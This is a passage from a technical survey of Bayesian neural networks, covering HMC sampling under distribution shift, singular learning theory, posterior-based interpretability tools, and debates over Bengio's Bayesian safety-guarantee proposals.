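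This pattern fits the proof. Neighbouring pixels in a clean image are strongly related, and noise breaks those relations, while moving or rotating a digit mostly preserves them. The sampled first-layer weights also fit the proof. Izmailov and colleagues found that, in both the fully connected and convolutional networks, these weights follow the prior along directions in which the training images hardly vary. In the convolutional network, the relevant variation is across small image patches instead of whole images. A prior with low variance in those directions recovered much of the lost accuracy, which further supports the explanation, though the Bayesian network still did worse than MAP on some corruptions.

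Results varied more when the dataset changed. When networks trained on handwritten digits were tested on house numbers, the convolutional Bayesian networks were almost 20 percentage points less accurate than MAP, but the fully connected ones did about as well as the alternatives. On STL-10 photographs, Bayesian networks trained on CIFAR-10 did better than MAP and worse than the ensemble. Small training sets also leave more directions unconstrained, and Izmailov and colleagues found that HMC could be less accurate than MAP on very small training sets even without a deliberate shift. Raina and Schmah's Bayesian network, which had a different prior, was more accurate than an ordinary one after training on 500 digits, so a small training set does not always have this effect.

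### Why detection and accuracy can come apart

Suppose a ten-class classifier receives a very noisy photograph of a cat. In each posterior sample, the weights in directions that the training data don't constrain turn the noise into a different random signal, so the samples favour different classes. The averaged probabilities might be 0.13 for "dog", 0.12 for "cat" and about 0.09 for each of the others. The label is wrong, but the low top probability is a clear warning that the input is unusual. A MAP network, whose weights in those directions are zero, might correctly label the photograph "cat" with a probability of 0.95, which gives no sign that the photograph is noisy.

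Accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest predicted probability, and AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the images, so the same random weights can lower one and raise the other.

HMC's lower accuracy on corrupted images did not consistently come with correspondingly lower confidence. If it had, HMC would have stayed well calibrated on these images, but its calibration was better than that of other methods on some corruptions and worse on others.

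The mechanism may also have little effect on predictions for clean photographs of unfamiliar objects. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph of a teapot are related in much the same way as those in a photograph of a cat. The teapot photograph would then hardly activate the unconstrained directions in the first layer, and any disagreement would have to come from deeper in the network. This would help explain why HMC was barely better than a deep ensemble at detecting CIFAR-100 images, although Izmailov and colleagues did not test this explanation.

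### Did the chains converge?

These results apply to the posterior only if HMC sampled it properly. A standard test, R̂ ("R-hat"), compares a quantity's variance over all chains combined to its average variance within a chain. A value near 1 means the chains agree. If two long chains each have a variance of 1 and their averages are 0 and 0.2, R̂ is about 1.03. If the averages are 0 and 2, it is about 4.

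Izmailov and colleagues computed R̂ for the predicted class probabilities and for the weights. R̂ was below 1.1 for about 91 per cent of the probabilities on CIFAR-10 test images and for 98 per cent of those on film reviews. It was also low for most weights but very high for some, so the chains were clearly sampling from different distributions in weight space.

Critics object that the posterior is a distribution over weights, so the chains have to mix over weights. Many weight settings can define the same function, and simple functions tend to have more of them. If a sampler reaches all the right functions but spends too little time on those that take up a lot of weight space, its average will give too much influence to functions that take up little, which may generalise worse. All the chains could have this error and still give similar results.

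Izmailov and colleagues reply that predictions depend on functions, not on the weights that produce them, and that they found no evidence of poor mixing in the predictions. They also ran two chains on a one-dimensional regression problem with three separated groups of points. The chains gave almost identical predictions, with high uncertainty away from the data. This was a favourable test, because they had drawn the true function from the network's own prior. They accept that no test can rule out a large region of the posterior that every chain has missed.

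Swapping two hidden neurons, with their weights, leaves a network's function unchanged. Two chains that settle in swapped copies of the same region will therefore produce high R̂ values for some weights, even if their functions have the same distribution. So high R̂ values for some weights do not show that the predictions are wrong. Chains can also agree in their predictions while sharing an error, which comparing them cannot reveal.

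HMC was six points more accurate than a single network on clean images and fell behind only under corruption. The objection gets some of its appeal from the idea that exact Bayesian inference should never generalise worse than ordinary training. Under corruption, that depends on the prior, because averaging over the posterior is guaranteed to give the best predictions on average if the true function is a draw from the prior. Under a Gaussian prior with the same variance for every weight, a lit border pixel affects the label as much as any other pixel does, though for real digits it should not affect the label at all.

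The objection does not undermine the explanation for the loss of accuracy either. The proof about unconstrained weights concerns the exact posterior, and HMC samples almost perfectly in those directions however badly it mixes elsewhere. The exact figures are less reliable, especially for shifted inputs. One chain predicted the same class as the other two combined on 94 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images, but on 86 per cent of corrupted ones. Agreement would fall somewhat even with perfect mixing, because the average of a few hundred networks fluctuates more when the networks disagree more. The follow-up study used a single chain of 100 iterations for each model, so it could not compare chains.

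### Cooling the posterior

One proposed remedy for corrupted inputs is to sample from a sharpened version of the posterior,

p_T(w | D) ∝ (p(D | w) p(w))^(1/T)

where T is a temperature. At T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. A "cold" posterior has T below 1, and as T approaches 0 it shrinks to the MAP solution. With a Gaussian prior, cooling multiplies the prior variance by T and counts each training label 1/T times. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) shows more generally that a cold posterior is a proper Bayesian posterior for a different prior and likelihood.

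Most of the debate about cold posteriors concerns why they often improve predictions on familiar data. Izmailov and colleagues traced the effect largely to data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) still treats the effect as a possible sign that the Bayesian model itself is wrong.

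Cooling the posterior initially looked promising for shifted inputs. On noisy MNIST digits, HMC at T = 0.001 was about as accurate as ordinary training. Changing the width of the prior at T = 1 did not close the gap between HMC and ordinary training, perhaps because a narrower prior also shrinks the weights that the network needs to fit the labels. Izmailov and colleagues expected cooling to help on CIFAR-10-C too. In their follow-up, they found that T = 0.01 helped against some kinds of noise, reduced accuracy on MNIST digits with altered brightness or added stripes, and improved average accuracy only slightly.

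Cooling the posterior need not affect out-of-distribution detection. Raising a Gaussian density to the power 1/T multiplies its variances by T. In the linear model where x₂ was always zero in training, cooling to T = 0.1 therefore reduces the function's standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.03 at the familiar input (1, 0) and from 3.00 to 0.95 at the novel input (1, 3). The standard deviation is still 30 times as large at the novel input. A detector that ranks inputs by the function's variance would give the same ranking at every temperature, although in a real network the ranking could change.

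### Newer samplers

The HMC experiments date from 2021, and sampling now takes much less compute. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) describes a sampler up to ten times faster than its predecessors, but it still needs the gradient over the full dataset at each step. Sommer, Diao and colleagues adapted the approach to small batches of data in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026). They found that small batches bias the samples because gradient noise is stronger in some weight directions than in others. This could matter for novel inputs, since directions that the data do not constrain receive no gradient noise.

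Thiagarajan, Zaki and Shields (2025), in *Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, first fit a variational approximation and use it to find which weights contribute to the uncertainty of the predictions. A large share contribute little, which they use to speed up HMC. Which weights these are depends on the inputs used for the check. On ordinary MNIST digits, a weight attached to a black border pixel contributes nothing, but it may account for most of the uncertainty on an input where that pixel is not black.

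The largest sampling effort so far is that of Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, who drew up to 10 million samples from 10,000 chains, though on small networks. They found that as a network gains more neurons than it needs, the distribution of each single weight comes to resemble its prior. Their simplest example has one input and M hidden neurons without activation functions:

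f(x) = (u₁v₁ + … + u_M v_M) x

The data determine only the sum in brackets. If the sum has to equal 1, the covariance between a neuron's two weights is 1/M, or 0.01 with 100 neurons, and each weight's variance is almost the same as under the prior, even though the network has learned from the data. Kobialka and colleagues found intricate correlations between weights in larger networks. By contrast, the mean-field networks in Sheinkman and Wade that returned to their prior had stopped fitting the data.

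A local approximation explains why this happens in general: the posterior keeps the prior's variance along any direction in weight space that leaves all the training outputs unchanged. Moving along some of these directions changes no prediction on any input, as with the spare neurons discussed earlier. Weights that look like draws from the prior therefore do not show that the network will be uncertain about an out-of-distribution input such as a teapot.

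The study also bears on the dispute over convergence. In wide networks, the weight distributions had no gaps once Kobialka and colleagues combined many chains, and predictions on test data improved little after the first 10 to 20 chains. By that standard, the 2021 study may have used too few chains. It ran only three, though each took about 20 million gradient steps, compared with about 60,000 for most of the newer chains. The newer chains started from trained networks, and a single chain seldom moves between distant regions. The share of chains in each region may therefore reflect where training ended rather than the region's posterior probability, which is the kind of error the 2021 study's critics had in mind.

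Kobialka and colleagues compared sampling chains with ensembles, but only on in-distribution data. On a small regression dataset, ten chains gave much better predictive distributions than an ensemble of 125 networks that used about the same computation. For a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, the chains were only slightly more accurate than an equally large ensemble, at 82.7 per cent compared with 82.2.

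In *Scalable Bayesian Monte Carlo*, Liang, Lukens and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on 1,000 handwritten digits from 0 to 7 and used 8s, 9s, random noise and noisy digits as novel inputs. Sampling the true posterior took at least ten times as long as training a MAP solution, even with many chains in parallel. To save time, they replaced the prior with a Gaussian centred on the MAP solution, with a tenth of the original variance, and ran short chains from there. The table gives accuracy and average mutual information. The long HMC run served as the reference for the true posterior and took more than 100 times as many passes through the data as the other methods.

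| Method | Accuracy | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions | Novel inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long HMC run | 93.6% | 0.097 | 0.410 | 0.713 |
| Deep ensemble | 92.4% | 0.010 | 0.055 | 0.122 |
| Short HMC | 78.4% | 0.303 | 0.325 | 0.598 |
| Short HMC, centred on MAP | 93.0% | 0.056 | 0.265 | 0.459 |

Liang and colleagues conclude that deep ensembles systematically underestimate epistemic uncertainty, and the ensemble's values are far lower than those of the long HMC run. But detection depends more on the relative difference in uncertainty between familiar and novel inputs than on its overall level. In the ensemble, mutual information was on average about 12 times as high for novel inputs as for correctly labelled digits. In the long HMC run, it was about 7 times as high. These averages don't determine an AUROC, but they are no evidence that the ensemble would rank inputs worse than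 the long HMC run. The short HMC run had high uncertainty on novel inputs but also on digits that it labelled correctly, so the ratio was only 2.

Unlike cooling, centring the prior on the MAP solution mostly removes uncertainty about what the data leave undetermined. This protects accuracy under noise but weakens the signal for detection. In the linear model above, the standard deviation stays at about 0.10 at the familiar input but falls from 3.00 to 0.95 at the novel one, so the ratio falls from 30 to 10.

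In a more direct test, Liang and colleagues trained a second network to predict from these uncertainties whether the classifier's label would be wrong, counting every label for a novel input as wrong. The AUROC was 0.855 with a deep ensemble, 0.885 with one set of short chains centred on the MAP solution and 0.892 with eight sets. The second network was trained on 2,000 novel inputs, which a detector in use would usually lack. Liang and colleagues write that measuring distance to the training data is arguably the only reliable way to detect novel inputs, and that Bayesian networks may offer an improvement that takes fewer resources because they do not need the training data at prediction time.

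## Whether posterior samples disagree on novel inputs or share the same mistake

A perfect sampler draws networks in proportion to their posterior probability, so its samples can show only as much disagreement as the posterior contains. Suppose that in every training photograph the cats are indoors and the dogs are outdoors. Some networks might label the animals by shape and others by background. They agree on all these photographs but disagree about a cat on a lawn. If the posterior gives both kinds of network appreciable weight, their disagreement signals that the photograph is unusual. If nearly all the weight is on networks that use the background, the samples will share the mistake of labeling the cat a dog with high confidence.

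As shown earlier, when two weight settings make the same predictions on every training input, the data do not change the ratio of their probabilities. But a kind of network occupies a whole region of weight space, and the data can shift probability between two such regions even when the best networks in both fit equally well.

### Why simpler regions gain weight

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how posterior weight is distributed when there are many data. It applies to models in which different weights can give the same function, as they can in neural networks. For a region U around a well-fitting weight setting u, the leading terms are

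−log Z(U) ≈ n L(u) + λ log n

Z(U) is the likelihood times the prior, integrated over the region U, which gives the region's posterior weight before normalisation. Here n is the number of training examples, L(u) is the average loss per example at u, and the learning coefficient λ measures the complexity of the solution. A region has less weight if its solution fits the data badly or is complex.

Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, explain λ as a rate at which volume shrinks. As ε gets smaller, the prior volume of the weight settings near u whose expected loss is within ε of the best falls roughly in proportion to ε^λ. In a classical statistical model with d weights, λ is d/2. In the simplest singular models, it is half the number of directions in weight space that affect the predictions. In the linear model where x₂ always equals x₁, only the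 sum w₁ + w₂ affects the fit, so λ is 1/2. If the two features varied separately, λ would be 1.

This also explains the log n term. With n examples, the data typically determine the weights in each constrained direction to within about 1/√n. Each constrained direction reduces the region's volume by a factor of about √n, so 2λ of them reduce it by a factor of about n^λ. A complex solution requires precise values in more directions, so its volume shrinks more as data arrive.

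Murfet and colleagues define the learning coefficient λ for a model, a true distribution and a prior together, not for an architecture alone, although the choice of prior makes little difference to λ as long as it is positive around the solutions. Only inputs from the training distribution affect λ. If that distribution could never produce a photograph of a cat on a lawn, the network's output on such a photograph has no effect on λ.

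### Two solutions that fit equally well

Suppose the background region has a learning coefficient 5 lower than the shape region, and a network in one region gives the same outputs on every training photograph as a network in the other. The loss terms then cancel, and the background region's posterior weight is about n⁵ times the shape region's, where n is the number of training photographs. With 10,000 photographs, this factor is about 10²⁰.

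In the simplest singular models, a gap of 5 means ten extra constrained directions. With 10,000 examples, the data narrow each direction by a factor of about 100, for a combined factor of about 10²⁰. Real gaps can be much larger. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) derives exact formulas for small networks that add two numbers modulo a prime p. Under the paper's conditions, each hidden neuron a solution uses adds (3p − 1)/2 to λ, which is 145 when p is 97.

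If the two kinds of network had equal posterior probability and gave the cat on the lawn opposite labels with certainty, the mutual information would be 0.693 nats. With odds of 10²⁰ to 1 against the networks that use shape, it is below 10⁻¹⁸ nats, and a billion posterior samples would almost certainly include none of those networks.

No photograph contradicted the shape rule, but the data still produced a strong preference against it because of the imperfect networks around each solution. While the data are still narrowing down the weights, a complex region predicts the next example slightly worse than a simple one. Murfet and colleagues give the expected excess error of exact Bayesian prediction as about λ/n, provided that the network can represent the true distribution. A gap of 5 in λ makes a difference of only 0.0005 nats on the 10,000th photograph. Over all the photographs, the differences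 add up to about 5 log n, or 46 nats, which is a factor of e⁴⁶, or about 10²⁰.

Samples from the winning region can still disagree. In the linear model where x₂ was always zero in training, λ is only 1/2, but samples disagree about (1, 3) because the posterior over w₂ is the same as its prior. A low λ means the data leave many directions unconstrained, and some of them may affect predictions on novel inputs. Networks that all rely on the background could therefore disagree about a teapot while making the same mistake about the cat on the lawn.

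### When the complex solution fits slightly better

Suppose instead that the shape region's loss is lower by 0.01 nats per photograph. The log odds in favour of the background region are then 5 log n − 0.01n. They fall to zero when n / log n = 500, near n = 4,170, and the shape region is favoured for larger n.

| Training photographs | Log odds for the background region | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
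| 1,000 | 24.5 | 4.5 × 10¹⁰ to 1 for background |
| 3,830 | 3.0 | 19 to 1 for background |
| 4,170 | 0.0 | Even |
| 4,500 | −2.9 | 19 to 1 for shape |
| 10,000 | −53.9 | 2.7 × 10²³ to 1 for shape |

Both regions have at least 5 per cent of the weight only between about 3,830 and 4,500 photographs, so the samples disagree about the cat on the lawn mainly in that range. With fewer photographs, nearly all the samples follow the background rule, and with more, nearly all follow the shape rule.

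A loss gap of 0.01 could come from a few exceptional photographs. Suppose that each network gives a probability of 0.99 to the label its rule predicts, and that one training photograph in 460 shows a cat outdoors or a dog indoors. On each exception the background network's loss is higher by log(0.99/0.01), or 4.6 nats, which averages 0.01 over the whole set. In an actual training set, the ordinary photographs don't change the odds between the two networks, but each exception multiplies the odds in favour of the shape network by 99, so the preference switches to it at about the ninth or tenth exception.

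Both calculations assume many independent examples from one distribution, a positive prior and a smooth likelihood, which ReLU networks do not strictly have because ReLU has a kink at zero. They also assume that the smaller terms omitted from the formula are the same for both regions. If the background region started with a million times as much prior volume, for example, the switch would happen at about 5,700 photographs instead of about 4,170.

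The equal-loss case also requires the two solutions to have the same loss on the actual training set, as they do if their outputs match on every photograph. If only their expected losses matched, chance differences between their total losses would typically grow like √n and could outweigh the 46 nats.

### What training loss cannot separate

Underspecification means that the training distribution does not single out one solution. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) use singular learning theory to argue that underspecification matters for AI alignment, which they define as ensuring that a system is trying to do what a human wants. They worry about a simple solution that behaves as its designers intended on most training inputs but not elsewhere. Even if the intended behaviour has the lowest possible loss, the posterior may assign more probability to the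 simpler solution until there are enough data, as in the second calculation.

Two networks can perform equally well in training and compute their answers in different ways. More tests on familiar inputs would not reveal the difference, but a photograph of a cat on a lawn would distinguish a network that relies on shape from one that relies on background. Researchers therefore don't always have to study a network's internal structure, which matters most for differences that nobody has thought to test.

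Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider the objection that trial and error has been enough so far. They reply that engineers also built early steam engines by trial and error, but needed thermodynamics once they ran the engines at dangerous pressures. They admit that the understanding they want may be unattainable.

In some experiments, the simpler solution is the one that generalises. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe work by Carroll and colleagues in which small transformers (the architecture behind most language models) learned to do linear regression from examples in their input. The solution that generalised had a lower estimated λ than the one that memorised the training tasks. Cullen and colleagues also associate the generalising solution with a lower λ in their study of grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but generalises only much later. In such cases,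 a posterior that concentrates on the simple solution gives confident and correct predictions, as in the earlier example where the data ruled out the only other function. The formula predicts which solution the posterior prefers, but not whether that solution is correct on novel inputs.

### Tools that probe the posterior around one network

Some interpretability methods use posterior samples to study a trained network. They sample weights from a distribution that favours low training loss and stays close to the trained weights, then measure how the network's losses change.

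Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, measure whether two inputs depend on the same parts of a network. For inputs z and z′, the loss kernel is

K(z, z′) = Cov[loss on z, loss on z′]

with the covariance taken over the sampled weights. If the same weight changes harm both predictions, the covariance is positive. In a linear model with independent weights, the losses on (1, 0) and (0, 1) have zero covariance because one depends only on w₁ and the other only on w₂.

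Adam and colleagues trained a small transformer to perfect accuracy on addition and division modulo 97, with separate symbols for the two tasks. When they mapped 10,000 problems by their loss correlations, addition and division formed separate clusters. A smaller third cluster contained the trivial divisions of zero. The covariances between the two tasks were close to zero. The theory predicts this if the network solves the tasks with separate weights, but nobody had independently established that it does.

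They also applied the kernel to an image classifier, using 10,000 ImageNet validation photographs. The resulting map separated animals from objects and grouped dogs, birds and musical instruments, broadly matching a dictionary's hierarchy of concepts. The most strongly correlated photographs often shared a texture, colour or layout. A map like this might show that a classifier treats outdoor cats like outdoor dogs. In these experiments, however, they studied how networks process familiar kinds of input and did not use the kernel to predict errors on novel ones.

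A susceptibility measures how the average of a quantity φ over the sampled weights responds to a change in the data. If a number h controls the data distribution, the susceptibility is proportional to the rate at which this average changes with h. For the cat and dog classifier, h could be the share of cats photographed outdoors and φ the loss on outdoor cats. Researchers can estimate the susceptibility from a covariance over the sampled weights, without retraining the network.

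In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) used this method to predict which training data would help a network learn faster, then tested the prediction. They trained a 15-million-parameter transformer on 16 × 16 grids in which a connected path of occupied squares ran from bottom to top. A parameter h, ranging from 0.35 to 0.6, controlled how densely the squares were filled. Susceptibilities for the squares that had to be occupied to complete a path suggested that the network would learn about paths more effectively from sparser grids. Networks retrained on data weighted towards sparse grids learned to produce such paths faster, and those retrained on denser grids learned more slowly.

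This is better evidence than a plausible map, because the retraining could have contradicted the prediction. But the prediction was about which training data help, not how a trained network would behave outside the original range of densities, and all the retraining data came from within that range.

Both tools also sample only around one trained network. If that network relies on the background, the samples may show how, but they are unlikely to include a distant solution that relies on shape.

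### Does ordinary training sample the posterior?

The same theory would apply to deep ensembles if ordinary training found solutions in proportion to their posterior probability. An idealised version of training would draw random weights from the prior until a setting fits the data. This samples the prior restricted to networks that fit, so solutions that occupy more volume turn up more often. Chris Mingard and colleagues reported in 2020 that stochastic gradient descent comes fairly close to this on small classification tasks such as handwritten digits. How often training produced a particular set of test labels correlated strongly with an estimate of that set's posterior probability. However, the test images resembled the training images, and the estimate relied on a Gaussian process approximation.

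Training can also find solutions in an order similar to that of Bayesian inference. In Carroll and colleagues' experiment, training approached the simpler solution before settling on the more complex one, much as the posterior shifts from one to the other when data accumulate. Cullen and colleagues caution against treating training steps as data. In grokking, the dataset stays fixed while the network moves from one solution to another. The learning coefficient can indicate which solution has more posterior weight, but the optimiser determines when, or whether, the network reaches it.

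Individual trained networks also differ from posterior averages in ways that more data does not remove. In classical models, the MAP solution and the posterior predictive have the same leading-order error with large training sets. Murfet and colleagues explain that in singular models the MAP solution's error is generally larger. In their experiments with small networks, sampling only the weights of the last layer or two improved on MAP. This result concerns new inputs from the training distribution.

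The amount of disagreement on novel inputs can differ greatly between methods, as it did between the long HMC run and the deep ensemble in Liang and colleagues' experiment. One possible reason is that an ensemble leaves out the spread around each solution. Ordinary training could then reach the shape and background regions in about the same proportions as the posterior, but with much less disagreement within each region.

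### The dispute over cautious Bayesian AI

Whether posterior samples share their mistakes became a practical question in a debate over Yoshua Bengio's plan to derive safety guarantees from Bayesian posteriors, which he outlined in a December 2023 talk, *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*. *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* gives part of the motivation, which is that a powerful AI must not make confidently wrong predictions about harm. An AI that keeps track of every plausible theory could refuse an action if any of them predicts a disaster.

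*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) develops this idea mathematically by searching for theories that are both cautious and plausible. A simple version multiplies each theory's posterior probability by its predicted probability of harm, then chooses the theory with the highest product. Suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and predict harm with probabilities of 0.001, 0.3 and 0.9. The products are 0.0009, 0.027 and 0.009, so the harm estimate is the second theory's 0.3, compared with a posterior average of 0.037.

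Because the chosen theory has the highest product, the true theory's product cannot exceed it. Rearranging gives

true probability of harm ≤ chosen theory's probability of harm × P(chosen theory | D) / P(true theory | D)

The bound is useful only if the true theory keeps a reasonable share of the posterior. If the theory that predicts harm is true but has a posterior weight of 10⁻²⁰, as the shape region did, the bound is far above 1, so it rules out nothing.

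Critics raised a similar problem in a discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* on the online forum LessWrong. Joar Skalse, a co-author of the 2020 experiments on training as posterior sampling, had written that Bayesian methods should handle novel situations more gracefully because ordinary machine learning keeps only one hypothesis at a time. He thought they might make bad generalisation less likely, or at least detectable. One critic replied that this depends on the prior, and that with an ordinary neural network's prior, the posterior will contain many networks with the same spurious correlation as a trained network or an ensemble.

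Skalse agreed that, under a neural network prior, a Bayesian learner should behave in the limit much like a very large ensemble. But he argued that ordinary networks give too much weight to one pattern when several fit the data, citing an agent trained to collect coins that learned to go right instead. He added that ensembles of five networks do not seem to help much in practice.

He suggested that an explicitly Bayesian method might cover the posterior with fewer resources than a huge ensemble, support provable guarantees, make it easier to reason about very unlikely events, or have a prior that designers can interpret and reprogram. He called these benefits speculative until there was a concrete algorithm to analyse. The critic thought that only the last would be valuable, and that it did not require Bayesian inference, since one could build an ensemble of interpretable models or regularise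 an ordinary network to match the desired prior.

Drawing more samples would help in some cases. If the alternative solution has 5 per cent of the posterior weight, five independent samples will all miss it 77 per cent of the time, and 100 samples 0.6 per cent. If its weight is 10⁻²⁰, no feasible number of samples is likely to include it.

A programmable prior could address that case too. Suppose a designer writes the shape rule and the background rule as two complete theories with no adjustable weights, and gives the background rule 1,000 times the prior probability of the shape rule. If both make the same predictions on the training photographs, the ratio is still 1,000 to 1 after 10,000 photographs. The factor of n⁵ does not arise, because neither theory has weights for the data to narrow down. The critic is right that the result depends mostly on the choice of hypotheses, but Bayes' rule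 still leaves some probability on the shape rule, which a method that selects one best-fitting theory would not.

The critic also asked how an AI that had to satisfy a million models could ever act. Skalse replied that models can differ in detail and still agree on what matters. A randomly chosen building almost certainly has a door, even though any particular floor plan for it may have a probability below one in a million. This answers the objection for actions that nearly all plausible theories predict to be safe, but it helps less on novel inputs, where plausible theories are most likely to differ in the harm they predict. Bengio also lists avoiding excessive caution as an open problem.

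### From a cautious oracle to Scientist AI

Bengio's plan has since developed into Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing its own goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) sets out the research plan, in which both of the system's components would ideally be Bayesian. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the components as a world model and an inference machine, both trained from scratch to approximate the posterior. One option is generative flow networks, which learn to sample candidate theories in proportion to a score.

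Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, emphasises that such estimates can approach the true posterior with more computation, without unlimited data. That would remove approximation errors, but if the posterior itself has concentrated on a spurious correlation, a more accurate estimate will reproduce the same mistake.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed version so far, but it is theoretical and reports no experiments. It proposes a predictor that estimates the probability that statements in ordinary language are true. The training data would distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X", so that the predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. A guardrail would withhold any answer that the predictor estimates would raise the odds of a specified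 harm by more than a set amount.

Bengio and colleagues' main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, and C limits how much training can increase that share. The proof is short, assuming C is finite. The safety case depends on both numbers being small enough, and they acknowledge that neither can be computed in practice.

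Bengio and colleagues illustrate why R might be tiny with a chatbot that severely harms 100 people, after 100 wrongly approved messages to each. If 1 per cent of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But if 1 per cent of predictors relied on a single spurious correlation that caused all the errors, the errors would not be independent, and the share would be 10⁻². They call their figure illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence, but the example shows how strongly the case for a small R depends on errors having separate causes.

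The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's own estimate of harm, not by actual outcomes. Bengio and colleagues exclude harms from honest mistakes due to limited data, and they treat whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards as a separate question. The guarantee therefore does not address the critic's worry about a spurious correlation in the posterior itself. They also assume that every future event shares a causal mechanism with some past event. This assumption allows evidence to carry over to new situations, but past data cannot establish that it will continue to hold.

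*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on LessWrong, raises a related objection about causes. Several causal models may fit the same observational data but predict different results from the same action. A falling barometer precedes storms, but records of readings and weather alone do not show whether forcing the needle down would cause a storm. The objection is weaker if the training data include experiments, as Bengio and colleagues intend. It still applies to actions that nobody has tried and that known mechanisms do not cover.

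Bengio and colleagues suggest testing part of their argument by training many predictors from independent random starts and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it, since every predictor might share a mistake that the researchers did not look for.

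## Whether behaviour on novel inputs can be specified in advance

Photographs of cats and dogs do not determine what a network trained on them predicts for a teapot. Its designer could try to specify that prediction before training, but this requires information that the photographs do not contain. Researchers have supplied such information through assumptions about which features matter, a preferred distribution over functions, and real or invented examples from outside the training data. These additions change predictions on novel inputs, but how much they help depends on whether those inputs are the kind the designer had in mind.

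### A prior shaped by the training inputs

The weights on a border pixel that is black in every training image keep their prior, so predictions become erratic when that pixel lights up. Izmailov and colleagues propose narrowing the prior in such directions. They shift the inputs so that every feature averages zero, then compute the covariance matrix

Σ = (x₁x₁ᵀ + … + xₙxₙᵀ) / (n − 1)

The EmpCov ("empirical covariance") prior gives each first-layer neuron's incoming weights the distribution N(0, αΣ + εI). The number α sets the scale, and ε is a small positive constant that keeps the variance above zero in every direction. The later layers keep an ordinary Gaussian prior.

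Along a direction v of length 1, the prior variance of the weights is

α vᵀΣv + ε

where vᵀΣv is the variance of the training inputs in that direction. If the inputs never vary along v, the prior variance is just ε. The data cannot change it, so the posterior variance is ε as well. Where the inputs vary a lot, the prior is wide and the data narrow it. For a convolutional layer, Σ is the covariance of the small image patches that the filter covers.

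In the linear model whose second feature was always zero, EmpCov with α = 1 and ε = 0.01 gives w₂ a prior variance of 0.01, the smaller of the two values compared earlier. The function's standard deviation at the novel input (1, 3) is then about 3 times that at the familiar input (1, 0), compared with about 30 times when the prior variance is 1. With ε = 0.0001, the standard deviation is about 0.10 at both inputs, so the model's uncertainty no longer distinguishes them.

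EmpCov therefore makes predictions more stable by removing disagreement that could have been used to detect that the input is novel. Izmailov and colleagues argue that a network should not be very uncertain about an image that is slightly corrupted but still easy to recognise. They measured accuracy and the quality of the predicted probabilities, which do not show how much worse the network becomes at detecting novel inputs.

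The prior is based on the assumption that a direction absent from the training inputs has no bearing on the label. That is very plausible for a border pixel. But if a control system's smoke sensor read zero throughout training, the same prior would make the system almost ignore smoke.

EmpCov improved accuracy under most shifts for a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and made both competitive with deep ensembles. Even with EmpCov, the CIFAR-10 network did worse than a MAP solution on images with altered contrast. For a convolutional network on MNIST, EmpCov raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7 to 58.3 per cent, but it barely helped with fog or changes in brightness.

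Fog and brightness changes shift the average pixel value. Adding a constant c to every pixel changes a filter's output by c times the sum of the filter's weights. If that change is negative enough, the ReLU outputs zero everywhere and the filter passes nothing to later layers. Izmailov and colleagues designed a second prior that favours filters whose weights sum to nearly zero. It helped a great deal with fog and brightness but not with Gaussian noise, so each prior helped with the type of corruption it was designed for.

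EmpCov can also favour the wrong features, because a feature that varies a lot in training may not be relevant. In one test, ten added pixels revealed the correct digit in every training image but not in the test images. These pixels accounted for much of the variation in the training inputs, so EmpCov allowed them large weights. The fully connected network was 87.0 per cent accurate with EmpCov and 90.8 per cent accurate with an ordinary Gaussian prior.

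### Stating the prior over functions

Plausible functions may be easier to describe than plausible weights. A designer who wants uncertainty to increase with distance from the data could choose a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel, then look for a network that behaves like it.

Matsubara and colleagues proposed the ridgelet prior in 2021 to construct a weight prior directly from a Gaussian process. The ridgelet transform turns a function into output weights with which a wide one-layer network approximately reproduces that function. Applying the transform to a Gaussian process gives a Gaussian distribution over those weights. Other methods adjust the settings of a weight prior until the outputs of randomly drawn networks match the Gaussian process at a chosen set of inputs.

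In both approaches, the match holds only over a region chosen in advance. Far enough along any straight line in input space, the neurons of a one-layer tanh network level off, so every sampled function becomes flat. Samples from a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel keep fluctuating. A ridgelet prior for a tanh network can therefore reproduce these fluctuations inside the chosen region, but not indefinitely far outside it.

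Function-space variational inference dispenses with the weight prior and puts the desired distribution over functions into the training objective. It chooses a distribution q over the weights to maximise

average of log p(D | w) over q − KL(Q ‖ P)

where P is the prior over functions and Q is the distribution over functions that q implies. To make the second term workable, *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) compares P and Q only through the function's values at finite sets of inputs, called measurement sets. The full divergence is the supremum of these comparisons over all such sets.

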